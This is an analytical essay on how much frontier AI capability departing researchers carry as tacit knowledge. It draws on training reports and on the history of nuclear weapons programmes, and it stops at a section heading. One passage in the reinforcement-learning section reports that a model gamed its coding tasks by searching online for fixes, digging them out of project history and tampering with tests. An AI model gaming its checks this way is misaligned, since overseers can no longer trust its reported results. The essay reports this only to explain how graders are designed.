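# How much frontier AI capability travels in researchers' heads

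## What would it mean for AI capability to travel in someone's head?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their researchers often change employers, and some leave to start their own labs. For example, former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

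A researcher who resigns leaves the chips behind and has no right to take the code or the data. They do take know-how, meaning facts the employer keeps secret, practised skill, and judgment about which ideas are worth trying. Some of the ability to build frontier models may therefore move with them. How much depends on what the chips, code and data contribute.

### What a team needs to train a frontier model

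A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by finding good values for these parameters, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct text more probable. Grammar, facts and reasoning all help with prediction, so the model acquires some of each. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software. An automatic test, another model or a person scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

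Both stages use compute, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense, at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Customers' queries account for less than a third of that. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to calculations from the same filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The filing also mentions capacity that Anthropic bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so even a well-funded newcomer may have to wait for chips.

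Money is the second input. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised a total of $141 billion and committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. Data and code are also inputs. Some of the data is public, and some is bought, licensed or made in-house. The code includes the software that spreads one training run over thousands of chips and restarts it when some fail.

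The last input is people. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) gave a reason why they might matter more in AI than elsewhere in computer science. Researchers had only a limited understanding of why deep learning works, so they had written little of it down as settled method. For this reason, the paper concluded, trained scientists played a larger part in producing new results. The field has published a great deal since then, and the argument is weaker wherever a good recipe now exists.

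### Knowledge that people can write down, and knowledge that they can't

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) adopts the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Knowledge is explicit if someone can put it into words or symbols. Anyone can then store it, copy it and pass it on without its author. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into such a form, and it passes mainly through practice and personal contact.

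The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who put it as "we can know more than we can tell". In his stock example, a person can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how the balancing works (Polanyi, 1962, *Tacit Knowing*). He explains that the cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and knows those acts only through what they achieve together. Attending to them directly spoils the performance, much as a batsman loses the stroke if he looks at the bat.

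Polanyi also argues that people can teach skills they can't fully put into words, because instructions leave a gap that the pupil has to close by intelligent effort. A textbook of diagnosis lists the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. By the same reasoning, someone could read a manual listing the signs of a failing training run and still miss one.

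"Has not been" and "perhaps cannot be" are very different conditions, though. The sociologist Harry Collins, who began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, came to think that writers on tacit knowledge had treated several different things as one. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separates three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". The people who have it may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". An AI example of the second case would be a data team whose members all know that one source of text ruins a model but never tell a new colleague, because they assume everyone knows.

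Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. It matters less in AI than in surgery or glass-blowing, because people train models at keyboards. The nearest equivalent is probably perceptual. An engineer glances at the curves from a training run and senses that the run is about to go wrong before she can say what tipped her off. Collins thinks science could in principle spell out this kind of knowledge too, and a colleague who studied the engineer for long enough might be able to write an alarm that detects the same problem.

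Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, as the rules of a living language do, and Collins cannot foresee anyone putting it fully into words. An AI example is judging which new papers deserve an expensive experiment. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using this sort of knowledge, which forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts. Their claim is about science in general. If it holds for AI, researchers learn this judgment by belonging to such a group, and no set of stolen documents would contain it.

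Collins adds that all three feel alike to the learner. They usually occur together, and as long as nobody has spelled them out, the learner can acquire any of them only by spending time with someone who has it.

### Unpublished facts, tacit skill and team knowledge

Collins sorts knowledge by what keeps it from being spelled out. For a researcher who changes jobs, it is more useful to sort knowledge by how it leaves the employer. The first category is unpublished facts, which a researcher could state in a few sentences but the employer keeps secret. Collins would count these as relational tacit knowledge, but they are separate here because a researcher could email them without changing jobs. The second is tacit skill, which a researcher could not pass on by email. The third is team knowledge, which is knowledge of how particular specialists work together, and no single member has all of it.

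An unpublished fact loses its value as a secret once somebody publishes or rediscovers it. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before the rival lab DeepMind published them. (The laws describe how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text.) A speaker in ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI* recalls that George Hotz, a guest on a podcast, revealed that GPT-4, whose design OpenAI did not disclose, was a mixture of experts, a network in which only some parts work on any given word. Employers can guard such facts with confidentiality agreements and by telling fewer people, but a rule against changing jobs would not have prevented the podcast disclosure.

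Skill spreads more slowly. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes the early builders of cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators. They often could not build one without a student from Berkeley, even though they had the published papers of the Berkeley group that invented the machine. Skill also becomes obsolete in a different way. When PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine, and laboratories no longer needed such a technician. AI teams similarly turn skill into software. A confidentiality agreement does little to stop an employee from taking a skill elsewhere, because nobody can list what the person must not reveal. A restriction would have to apply to where the person works.

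Team knowledge moves only when a group moves. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues from Google. *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the four had worked together for 14 to 30 years, and that in its first days the team built its own version-control system, distributed file system and job scheduler. That pace could reflect a working team moving intact or four exceptional engineers using good coding tools, and the episode doesn't show which. If team knowledge matters most, one person who leaves takes little capability, and a rule would only need to stop groups from leaving together.

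People understandably merge the three, because an experienced person on the spot can be very useful even when everything that person knows is easy to state. Carrigan describes how Iran's early centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, kept breaking apart. Engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving enough sweat to unbalance the rotors. Carrigan offers this as a case of missing tacit knowledge, but an experienced centrifuge builder could have said "wear gloves" over the telephone. The builder might never have thought to say it, though, without seeing the technicians' bare hands.

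### The question as a comparison

We can define the value of know-how by comparing two hypothetical teams of able researchers with the same number of chips, the same money and the same access to published papers, code and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). Only one team includes veterans, people who have worked on training models at a frontier lab. The catch-up time is how long a new team needs to match a performance level that some lab has already reached. If the team without veterans needs *T*₀ months and the team with them needs *T*ᵥ, then the know-how saves *T*₀ − *T*ᵥ months at that level.

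The knowledge researchers carry in their heads is better measured by how much time it saves than by whether a team can succeed without it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably does not stop a nuclear weapons programme, though the programme fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer. The same may well be true of AI, where outsiders have papers and working models to learn from. The time saved will also depend on the level of capability a team is trying to reach. Veterans may save it very little time in matching two-year-old capabilities whose methods are published, but a good deal more in matching last month's.

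Compute has to be equal in the comparison because it can outweigh every other factor. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that if a compute-rich lab and a compute-poor lab gain equally from the same trick, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. One can also express the veterans' advantage as how many times more compute the other team would need to finish on the same day. This works because better methods get more out of each operation, which is the idea behind "effective compute" in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation.

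Nobody has run this experiment. Buck comes closest to a direct guess in his post, where he estimates that access to one AI company's private information is worth about as much as knowing now what well-connected outsiders will know in 2.5 months. He says he is unsure of the figure, though company staff he asked gave a similar one. But he was asking what would help him with AI safety, and he counted only information. Someone building a lab would want different information, as well as the skill and the colleagues.

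*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closest to a statistical measure of what researchers carry in their heads. It uses data on 809 models to estimate how well each developer's models perform for their training compute and release period, and treats consistent differences between developers as their "secret sauce". This measure may overstate what people carry, because it includes the effects of datasets and in-house teacher models as well as know-how. It may also understate it, because most large developers employ veterans, and a comparison between developers can't detect know-how they all share.

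The size of the gap matters for policy. Suppose governments barred companies from frontier development and reserved it for a joint international project. The companies' researchers would keep their knowledge. If a few dozen of them could rebuild the capability elsewhere within months, with resources that many investors or states could supply, people could get around the ban, and limits on where those researchers may work would be worth considering. If they would save a new team only a few weeks, or could do little without tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, the ban would depend mainly on controlling the chips, and limits on movement would restrict the researchers' freedom with little benefit.

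### Why the record of famous leavers does not settle it

It is hard to tell how much capability well-known researchers carry in their heads from what happens after they leave, because money and chips follow them. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* in December that Discovery Loop, which was about four months old and had a team of 43, had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet, Google's parent company. Thousands of people had applied for jobs within 24 hours of its launch, and Dean writes that the company already runs experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations. Rojas (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* that Mirendil, whose chief executive used to co-lead a team at Google DeepMind, raised $200 million at its launch in June 2026 and another $1 billion five months later. Existing labs also offer vast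 computing resources, along with pay and titles, to researchers they want to keep, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

So if Discovery Loop or Mirendil trains an excellent model, the founders' know-how or the billion dollars could explain it. Selection makes the cause even harder to identify, because investors back people they already expect to succeed, and researchers may choose to leave just when they have a promising idea.

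The bias can also run the other way, because a spinout with all the know-how it needs may still fall behind if it has too few chips. A billion dollars is a lot for a new company but little by the standards of frontier labs. Discovery Loop's whole round would have paid for about three and a half weeks of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

Investors also back founders from outside the frontier labs. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that wants to train models on far less data, raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $6 billion nine months after its launch. According to UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*, its founders are two brothers from graduate programmes at Stanford and a former Thiel Fellow who worked at the brain-implant company Neuralink while in college. The company has roughly as much money as Mirendil, so the two come close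 to a fair comparison of founders with and without frontier-lab experience. The comparison is imperfect because Flapping Airplanes can spend its billion on hiring veterans. Its founders are also trying to change the usual way of training a model, so a slow start could reflect a harder goal.

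## What do frontier researchers know that has not been published?

A veteran researcher's knowledge is most valuable to a new employer where little has been published. The leading developers described their training methods fairly freely until about the time of GPT-4 and then mostly stopped, according to a blog post by Arize, which sells tools for testing AI applications. Teams outside the leading group have since published long accounts of their work. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a small, 3-billion-parameter model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is a 109-page report on a model with a trillion parameters, about 35 billion of which are active for any given word. Marin, an open lab, posts its experiments and training logs online.

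None of these models was the best of its time. Microsoft AI compares its model with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest. Still, the documents cover every stage of a training project, and at each stage we can ask what a veteran could add.

### Choosing what the model reads

Before pretraining, a team decides what share of the text should be code, mathematics, web pages and so on. It can't afford to train a full-size model on each candidate mixture, so it trains small ones and compares their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models this way.

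Small-scale results misled Microsoft AI's team in an earlier generation of its models. In small models, a training mixture heavy in science and mathematics did better on scientific text than one that was about half code. The team then trained two larger models, one on each mixture, on about 20 trillion tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Midway through training, the code-heavy mixture overtook the other, and it finished ahead even on science. The team suspects two sources of good scientific text that contained many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and only 0.3% of the other, and a larger model may get less from such repetitive text. Before Microsoft AI published this finding, an employee could have passed the warning to a competitor in one sentence.

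Published advice on data mixtures often fails to transfer. Hugging Face started with 25% code because a research paper recommended it, saw scores on English benchmarks drop, and settled on 10%. Microsoft AI's final mixture is 54.6% code. The two teams had different goals, since Microsoft AI gives coding half the weight in the score it uses to rank mixtures. Researchers have to choose that score and then guess which differences seen in small models will persist in a large one. This is tacit skill, although much of it is knowing what to test.

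Microsoft AI does not disclose its full list of datasets and suppliers, partly for competitive reasons. A departing employee might remember part of the list, but the new employer would still have to buy or rebuild the data.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Microsoft AI tests a proposed change on a "ladder" of models of increasing size. It first fits a curve to the existing design:

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−α) + *E*

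Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute spent. *E* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and the team estimates *A* and α from its small models. If a new design reaches some loss with compute *C*′, the curve gives the compute the old design would have needed for the same loss. Dividing that by *C*′ gives the "efficiency gain". A gain of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more compute.

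Three successive redesigns brought Microsoft AI's total gain in compute efficiency to 1.69x. This is a rare public estimate of how much compute a team's design work saves. The gain is fairly modest, since a competitor with the older design could make up the difference by using 69% more compute. But the older design was already competent, so the figure does not include the benefit of what the team knew when it started.

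Open teams can make such forecasts too. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that Marin publicly committed to a predicted loss of 2.252 before a run of 10²³ operations, and that the finished model did slightly better. Microsoft AI's pretraining run was about sixty times larger, by the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. The method of forecasting is therefore explicit knowledge. A lab's fitted numbers are unpublished facts, but they apply to its own data and design and become much less useful after the next redesign. The skill is in noticing when a trend is about to break, as it did with the science-heavy mixture.

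A good learning-rate setting can take a whole team to find, even though it is easy to state and anyone can copy it once it is published. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and teams usually lower it as training goes on. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists its conclusions in a few words: a cosine-shaped decline works best, and a high rate is important. Microsoft AI lowered its rate to a tenth of the peak instead of the more common hundredth, because the smaller reduction gave better results after reinforcement learning. A specialist who watched only the pretraining loss could not have discovered this, since the benefit appears in a later stage that a different group may run.

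### Finding faults in a training run

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 chips for nearly a month, and much of its playbook describes what broke. Within hours of the launch, training speed collapsed because the storage system was moving training data to slower storage mid-run. The engineers fixed this, but the speed still dropped at intervals. They traced the remaining drops to a data-loading program. It built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so short tests had never exposed the problem.

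The team replaced the program, and the loss became noisier. This reminded them of a bug from a few years earlier, in which the software had shuffled documents but not the sequences inside a batch. They looked for the same fault and found it. The bug is easy to describe, and Hugging Face has written it down. But recognising it from a noisy loss curve is a tacit skill, and nobody would have thought to mention the old bug before the curve appeared.

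The worst fault did not show in the loss curve. After a trillion tokens, the new model was doing worse on benchmarks than an older, smaller Hugging Face model had at the same point. The engineers had already tested almost everything else that was new, so they suspected the code that split the model across two chips. Both chips were using the same random seed, so the two parts of the model had started with correlated values. The fix took a couple of lines of code, but the team discarded about an eleventh of the planned training and started again. They had first noticed the gap by comparing the new model with saved copies of the older one, and they found the bug within a day because so little else was untested. A researcher who moved to another lab would remember to keep such copies, but would not have the ones this team used.

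Larger training runs have more hardware failures. Lockwood, in notes on Microsoft AI's report, estimates that pretraining on 8,192 chips took 510 hours, about 38 of which were lost to failures, slowdowns, restarts and repeated work. Microsoft AI limits these losses with software that saves the model's state frequently and switches to spare machines. Shawn Wang, a podcast host, said in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) that this kind of expertise might be specific to one lab's equipment, and he doubted that a thief could take much of it without also taking the infrastructure. If he is right, the expertise is partly team knowledge and partly code, and a single engineer who leaves takes only some of it.

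### A loss spike in a large run

In 2025 Marin trained a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Marin's retrospective, the team mostly reused the recipe that had worked for a model a quarter of the size. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that persistent loss spikes appeared at around step 70,000. A spike is a sudden jump in the loss, which should be drifting down. The model may recover soon afterwards or not at all.

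When the loss spikes, the engineer on duty must first decide whether to intervene. Marin's team carried on because the loss recovered quickly and the model was far ahead of the lab's smaller models at equal compute, according to Marin's separate report on the spikes. This was a reasonable decision. Microsoft AI also left its run alone when spikes appeared early on, and its loss recovered every time. Marin's spikes continued, and the unstable period lasted 10,000 steps, which used roughly 335 billion tokens at about 33.5 million per step.

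If the engineer decides to act, the remedy depends on the cause, which could be a bad stretch of text, a faulty machine, updates that are too large, or a weakness in the model's design. The logs can help identify the cause. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) shows that when a team trained the 80-billion-parameter model IDEFICS on two kinds of data, the loss sometimes jumped on both and sometimes on only one. Microsoft AI found that its spikes mainly affected code and coincided with too many tokens going to a few of the model's "experts", the parts that work only on some words. In Marin's run, the parameter updates always jumped before the loss did.

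The best-known remedy for suspect text comes from PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. Its training loss spiked dozens of times at irregular intervals, and each time the team went back to an earlier saved copy and skipped the batches that might have caused the spike. The team never found the root cause, according to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024), which lists the episode as a bad combination of a batch and the state of the model. If so, the same text could be harmless at another point in training.

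The standard remedy for updates that are too large is to cap them. Marin's team had good reason to expect this to work, since it had seen the updates jump first and knew of earlier research with the same finding. The team tightened the limit on gradients (the signals from which the training program computes each update), ignored outlying batches and capped the updates themselves. None of these measures made much difference. In a blog post on the technique that finally helped, Mukherjee writes that the team also tried skipping the steps where spikes occurred and switching to Muon, a different algorithm for computing updates.

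A change to the model's design finally worked. A language model relates words to one another by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. If these numbers grow too large, the comparisons become extreme and training can become unstable. A technique called QK-Norm rescales the numbers before the comparison, and the finished model uses it, according to Marin's model card.

The published remedies gave the team a list of things to try, but didn't cover when to give up on small repairs and change the design of a model that had already used a great deal of compute. Making that decision takes tacit skill in weighing risks on partial evidence. Waiting wastes compute, changing the design can damage what the model has learnt, and making several changes at once makes it hard to see which one helped.

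The next team needs less of this knowledge because it can read Marin's retrospective and include QK-Norm from the start. Some developers now report large runs with no spikes. Researchers are also trying to automate detection. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026) treats instability as an engineering problem and uses monitors to catch it before a run fails.

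### Designing tasks and graders

In reinforcement learning, a model will exploit any weakness in its tasks or in the program that marks them. Microsoft AI made coding tasks from changes that programmers had submitted to public software projects. The model had to fix a bug and pass hidden tests. Arize's summary of the report describes how the model cheated. It searched the internet for the original fix, so the engineers cut off network access. It then found the fix in the project's stored history, so they deleted all history after the bug. It also tampered with the tests, so the graders now restore the test files before marking. Of 4.87 million submitted changes, about 266,000 became usable tasks.

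The tasks must also be the right difficulty. Microsoft AI's model makes up to 128 attempts at a problem and learns from the differences between better and worse attempts, so it learns almost nothing from a problem it always or never solves. The team keeps problems that the model solves between 10% and 80% of the time.

That range and the list of past tricks are now public, so any competitor can use them. Predicting the next trick takes skill, and a researcher who has watched several models cheat would probably be better at it. The 266,000 tasks belong to the employer, so a researcher who changed labs would have to build a new set.

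Long runs of this kind can also collapse. In Microsoft AI's early attempts, tiny numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them built up until the model's performance collapsed. Going back to the last copy that seemed good often failed, because the damage had begun many steps before anyone could see it. The team instead took the model from before reinforcement learning, trained it on about a million successful solutions from the failed run, and continued from there. They found that solutions from very early in the run did harm, and that a selection from several strong versions of the model worked better than solutions from the final version alone. Another team could have spent weeks finding this out, but a researcher who already knew it could explain it in about two sentences.

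### Remembering failures and choosing experiments

Hugging Face complains that research reports "only show what worked". The number of unreported trials can be large. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* includes an insider's account of Tülu 3, a project in which the non-profit institute Ai2 improved existing Llama models with further training. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved models in a little over four months, and hundreds of them came from experimental runs. Someone who was there would remember many of the failed experiments, most of which are unpublished and could each be described in a sentence.

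Labs have now published some of their dead ends. Hugging Face found that two automatic methods for choosing data mixtures did no better than careful manual tests. Microsoft AI found that picking the shortest old solutions for retraining worked worse than picking at random.

But such memories can mislead a new employer. Microsoft AI noticed that the best way to balance work among a model's experts could depend on whether each expert had a token limit. A researcher who remembers only that a method failed may talk a new team out of using it in a system where it would work. To be useful, the researcher has to remember why it failed, which the old team may never have found out.

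Experiments also compete for chips. Ai2's rule was to use the smallest model that gives a reliable signal. About 80% of its experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, about 19% used 70 billion, and only a handful used 405 billion. Hugging Face advises teams to try a change only if it would help their particular use or improve training. Many more ideas meet that standard than a lab has the chips to try, and neither document has a rule for choosing among them.

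Sometimes leaders commit a large run to a decision that experiments don't yet support, which people in the field call a "yolo run". Interconnects describes managing such runs well as a coveted skill. Of everything in this inventory, it is the hardest to imagine writing down. It also depends partly on the lab. Interconnects stresses that leaders need honest results from the people training the models, so someone with excellent judgment might choose badly in a lab where those results arrive late or distorted.

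### What the documents save a newcomer, and what they omit

Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Tülu 3 had more than twenty authors, but the Interconnects account estimates that applying its methods would take two to four focused engineers. The account also suggests that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. These are guesses by people who have trained many models, and a team of beginners would probably need more help. Still, they suggest that publication removes much of a veteran's advantage in building models as capable as those of a year or two ago.

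The omissions mostly concern newer work. The leading labs have published nothing as detailed about their current models. According to Interconnects, they also keep secret how they structure their training teams. They test models on hundreds of evaluations, compared with about ten for Tülu 3, and Interconnects says good practice for handling so many is far from established. Even Microsoft AI's report has a commercial purpose, as Arize points out. The company wants to sell businesses versions of its models adapted to their own data, and being open about its clean, licensed training data helps win their trust. Microsoft had hired experienced researchers to build the model, so its success doesn't show that a team without veterans could work from the report alone.

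### How valuable are the secrets?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that algorithmic secrets would be crucial to America's lead over China. He thought the labs guarded them so poorly that China could obtain them by spying or by hiring the people who knew them. His argument is mainly about unpublished facts, because a spy can copy a training method but not an engineer's ability to recognize a failing run.

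At least one later episode fits his view that a single fact can matter a great deal. Hugging Face observes that reinforcement learning really caught on among open developers only after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with an account of the method, in January 2025. Learning that the approach worked was enough to redirect a lot of other research. The episode also shows that such a secret can end when a competitor works out the method and publishes it.

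Buck, whose estimate of 2.5 months appeared earlier, thinks the companies have few important algorithmic secrets. He points out that open-weight models are not far behind, although their developers have less compute and worse data. He concedes that many of these models probably learnt from the outputs of closed ones, in which case their developers' methods are further behind than the models themselves. Some company researchers he knows had moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of inside information, and others said it had not made much difference.

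Buck and Aschenbrenner disagree less than it seems, because Buck was asking only about AI safety. A better learning-rate schedule could save a competitor millions of dollars, but it doesn't help with safety.

Putting a price on secrets also leaves out how hard it is to know which facts matter. QK-Norm takes a few lines of code, and researchers had published it by 2023. Marin's team still trained for some 70,000 steps without it, then tried several other fixes before adding it. An engineer who had seen the same problem in a model of that size might have recommended QK-Norm before the run began.

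## What does the spread of nuclear weapons show about copying without the original builders?

Marin's engineers struggled with a problem whose solution other researchers had already published. Several countries struggled in a similar way, on a far larger scale, when they tried to repeat the American nuclear weapons programme after 1945. The Soviet Union had stolen documents, Britain had people who had worked on the original bomb, and France had neither. Historians know roughly how long each country took, so these programmes provide a crude version of the comparison between teams with and without veterans.

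In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their 1995 study, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing and building a nuclear weapon takes skills that exist only in the people who practise them. They therefore call the common belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented largely wrong. They accept that textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but if the people with these skills died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the weapon. The study suggests that a gap of about two generations might be long enough. A new team without experienced people has the same problem from the start.

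The study draws on the history of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories, and on the record of later programmes.

### From 43 people to 3,000

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first bombs, opened in 1943. That April, the physicist Robert Serber gave new recruits five lectures on the relevant science, which already included the basic idea of the weapon. Some physicists thought little remained to be done. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because the laboratory's task would be too easy. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

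Many of the extra people worked on engineering problems that the physicists had dismissed as simple practical matters. The laboratory began as something like a large university physics department and became an organisation in which each newcomer had a narrow task. Individuals still mattered, especially when the work moved into a branch of physics that few of the scientists knew well. Their calculations became too formal, and most of the simple intuitions that helped them came from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist. Taylor had never built an atomic bomb either, but he brought skill from a neighbouring field.

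This history shows that published physics was not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that Los Alamos may only have needed explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, though they tentatively conclude that it needed tacit knowledge too. Much of what the laboratory produced was also measurements, which anyone could copy. We need to look at later weapons programs to find out how much of the work a second team would have to repeat.

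### What designers learn on the job

By the late 1980s, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated a nuclear explosion. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these programs left out important physics, and that they considered a prediction pretty good if the test came within 25% of it. Experienced designers had a feel for which parts of a program to trust. One of them had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

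According to the interviews, a physicist with a relevant background needed about five years to become a useful designer and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from eighty at the peak around 1976. Younger designers took their results to seniors who had seen many tests, and no design went into production without extensive review. Factory workers filled gaps in the specifications from experience, because the documentation was never exact enough to guarantee an identical product.

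The designers had an interest in stressing tacit knowledge. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and if only experienced people can judge a weapon, that is a good argument for letting them keep testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have liked to claim that their programs were sufficient. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of lobbying, but interviewing designers could still lead a study to give them too much credit, as the sociologist Benjamin Sims has objected.

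More importantly, these designers worked on advanced weapons, which left little margin for error. According to the study, simpler designs are more forgiving, and whether they require judgment is open to dispute. A newcomer who wants only a basic weapon may therefore need much less of the judgment the designers described.

The interviews also cover the three years from 1958 when the United States stopped nuclear testing. Some senior staff left towards the end of that period. Those who remained came to trust their computer programs more, especially the younger ones. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. The younger designers had plenty of explicit knowledge but lacked experience of seeing it fail.

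### Documents without people, and people without documents

The Soviet team that set out to copy the American atomic bomb had documents, but none of its members had worked on the Manhattan Project. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, was already working on his own design, but he and his colleagues decided that a copy would be safer.

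The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton at first asked for 70 people, and officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. His scientists knew little about mass production, so in 1948 the project brought in a senior mechanical engineer as his deputy. Khariton later said the documents had not reduced the experimental work much, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

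We should be careful with that remark, because a team that receives stolen plans has good reason to check them, and some of the repetition may have been caution. The documents also saved effort by letting the team pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. The four years include the time the country spent creating a whole nuclear industry after a devastating war, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken.

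Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but under an agreement with the Americans they had left their written records behind. Some of them helped to compile a manual from memory, hoping to reproduce the American bomb without repeating all the work. Fuchs himself also worked for Britain until his arrest, whereas the Soviet Union had only his documents. Britain began its programme in 1947 and tested its first bomb five years later, in 1952.

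| Programme | What it inherited | Start to first successful test | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Published physics | 3 years (1942–45) | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's documents, no veterans | 4 years (1945–49) | Many times the 70 first requested |
| Britain | More than 20 veterans, a manual from memory | 5 years (1947–52) | More than 1,000 on weapons by 1952 |
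| France | No veterans of weapon design | 5 years (1955–60) | More than 750 in 1957, tripling in two years |
| China | Soviet training and some papers, no veterans | About 9 years (1955–64) | Several hundred thousand, including uranium prospectors |
| Livermore, the second US laboratory | Los Alamos documents, few veterans, ready supply of material | 2½ years (1952–55) | A core of about 40 at the start |

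Differences in resources and priorities better explain why Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union. Treating Britain as the team with veterans and the Soviet Union as the team without them would imply that the veterans slowed Britain down, which is absurd. Britain put fewer resources into producing the nuclear material, which every programme needed before it could test anything. Other parts of the British state had different priorities and were slow to release skilled staff, while Stalin gave his programme top priority.

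The British also lost time by leaving the records behind, because they had to redo experiments whose numerical results were still at Los Alamos. These results were explicit knowledge, but people could not memorize them. The Soviet and British cases therefore differ in both experienced people and documents, so we can't learn from comparing them what experienced people would have added to a team that also had the documents.

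The British veterans also knew only part of the job. They had worked in many of the laboratory's divisions, but twenty-odd people could not cover everything that a staff of 3,000 did. They could list the bomb's components clearly and explain its principle, but they often did not know how the Americans had made a part, and they had only sketchy knowledge of some of the metalworking. A 1944 plan for a British atomic research establishment assumed fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers.

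Britain didn't build an exact copy either. It changed the design, partly because its team thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb. Dennis counts this among the signs that Britain had to reinvent American skills. But some of the change was surely a choice about acceptable risk, which a team with perfect knowledge of the original might also have made.

France, like Britain, took five years to develop a bomb, although none of its scientists had designed weapons in the Manhattan Project and only some had helped to produce the material. But France started eight years after Britain, when more information was public and the British test had shown that a middle-sized country could succeed. This makes it hard to tell how much the Manhattan Project veterans helped Britain.

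Experienced people pass on their skill only if they are willing to teach. Two Soviet weapon designers worked in China until 1960, but the Chinese learnt little from them. Their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When Moscow withdrew its experts, the two left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and found useful.

### A second American laboratory

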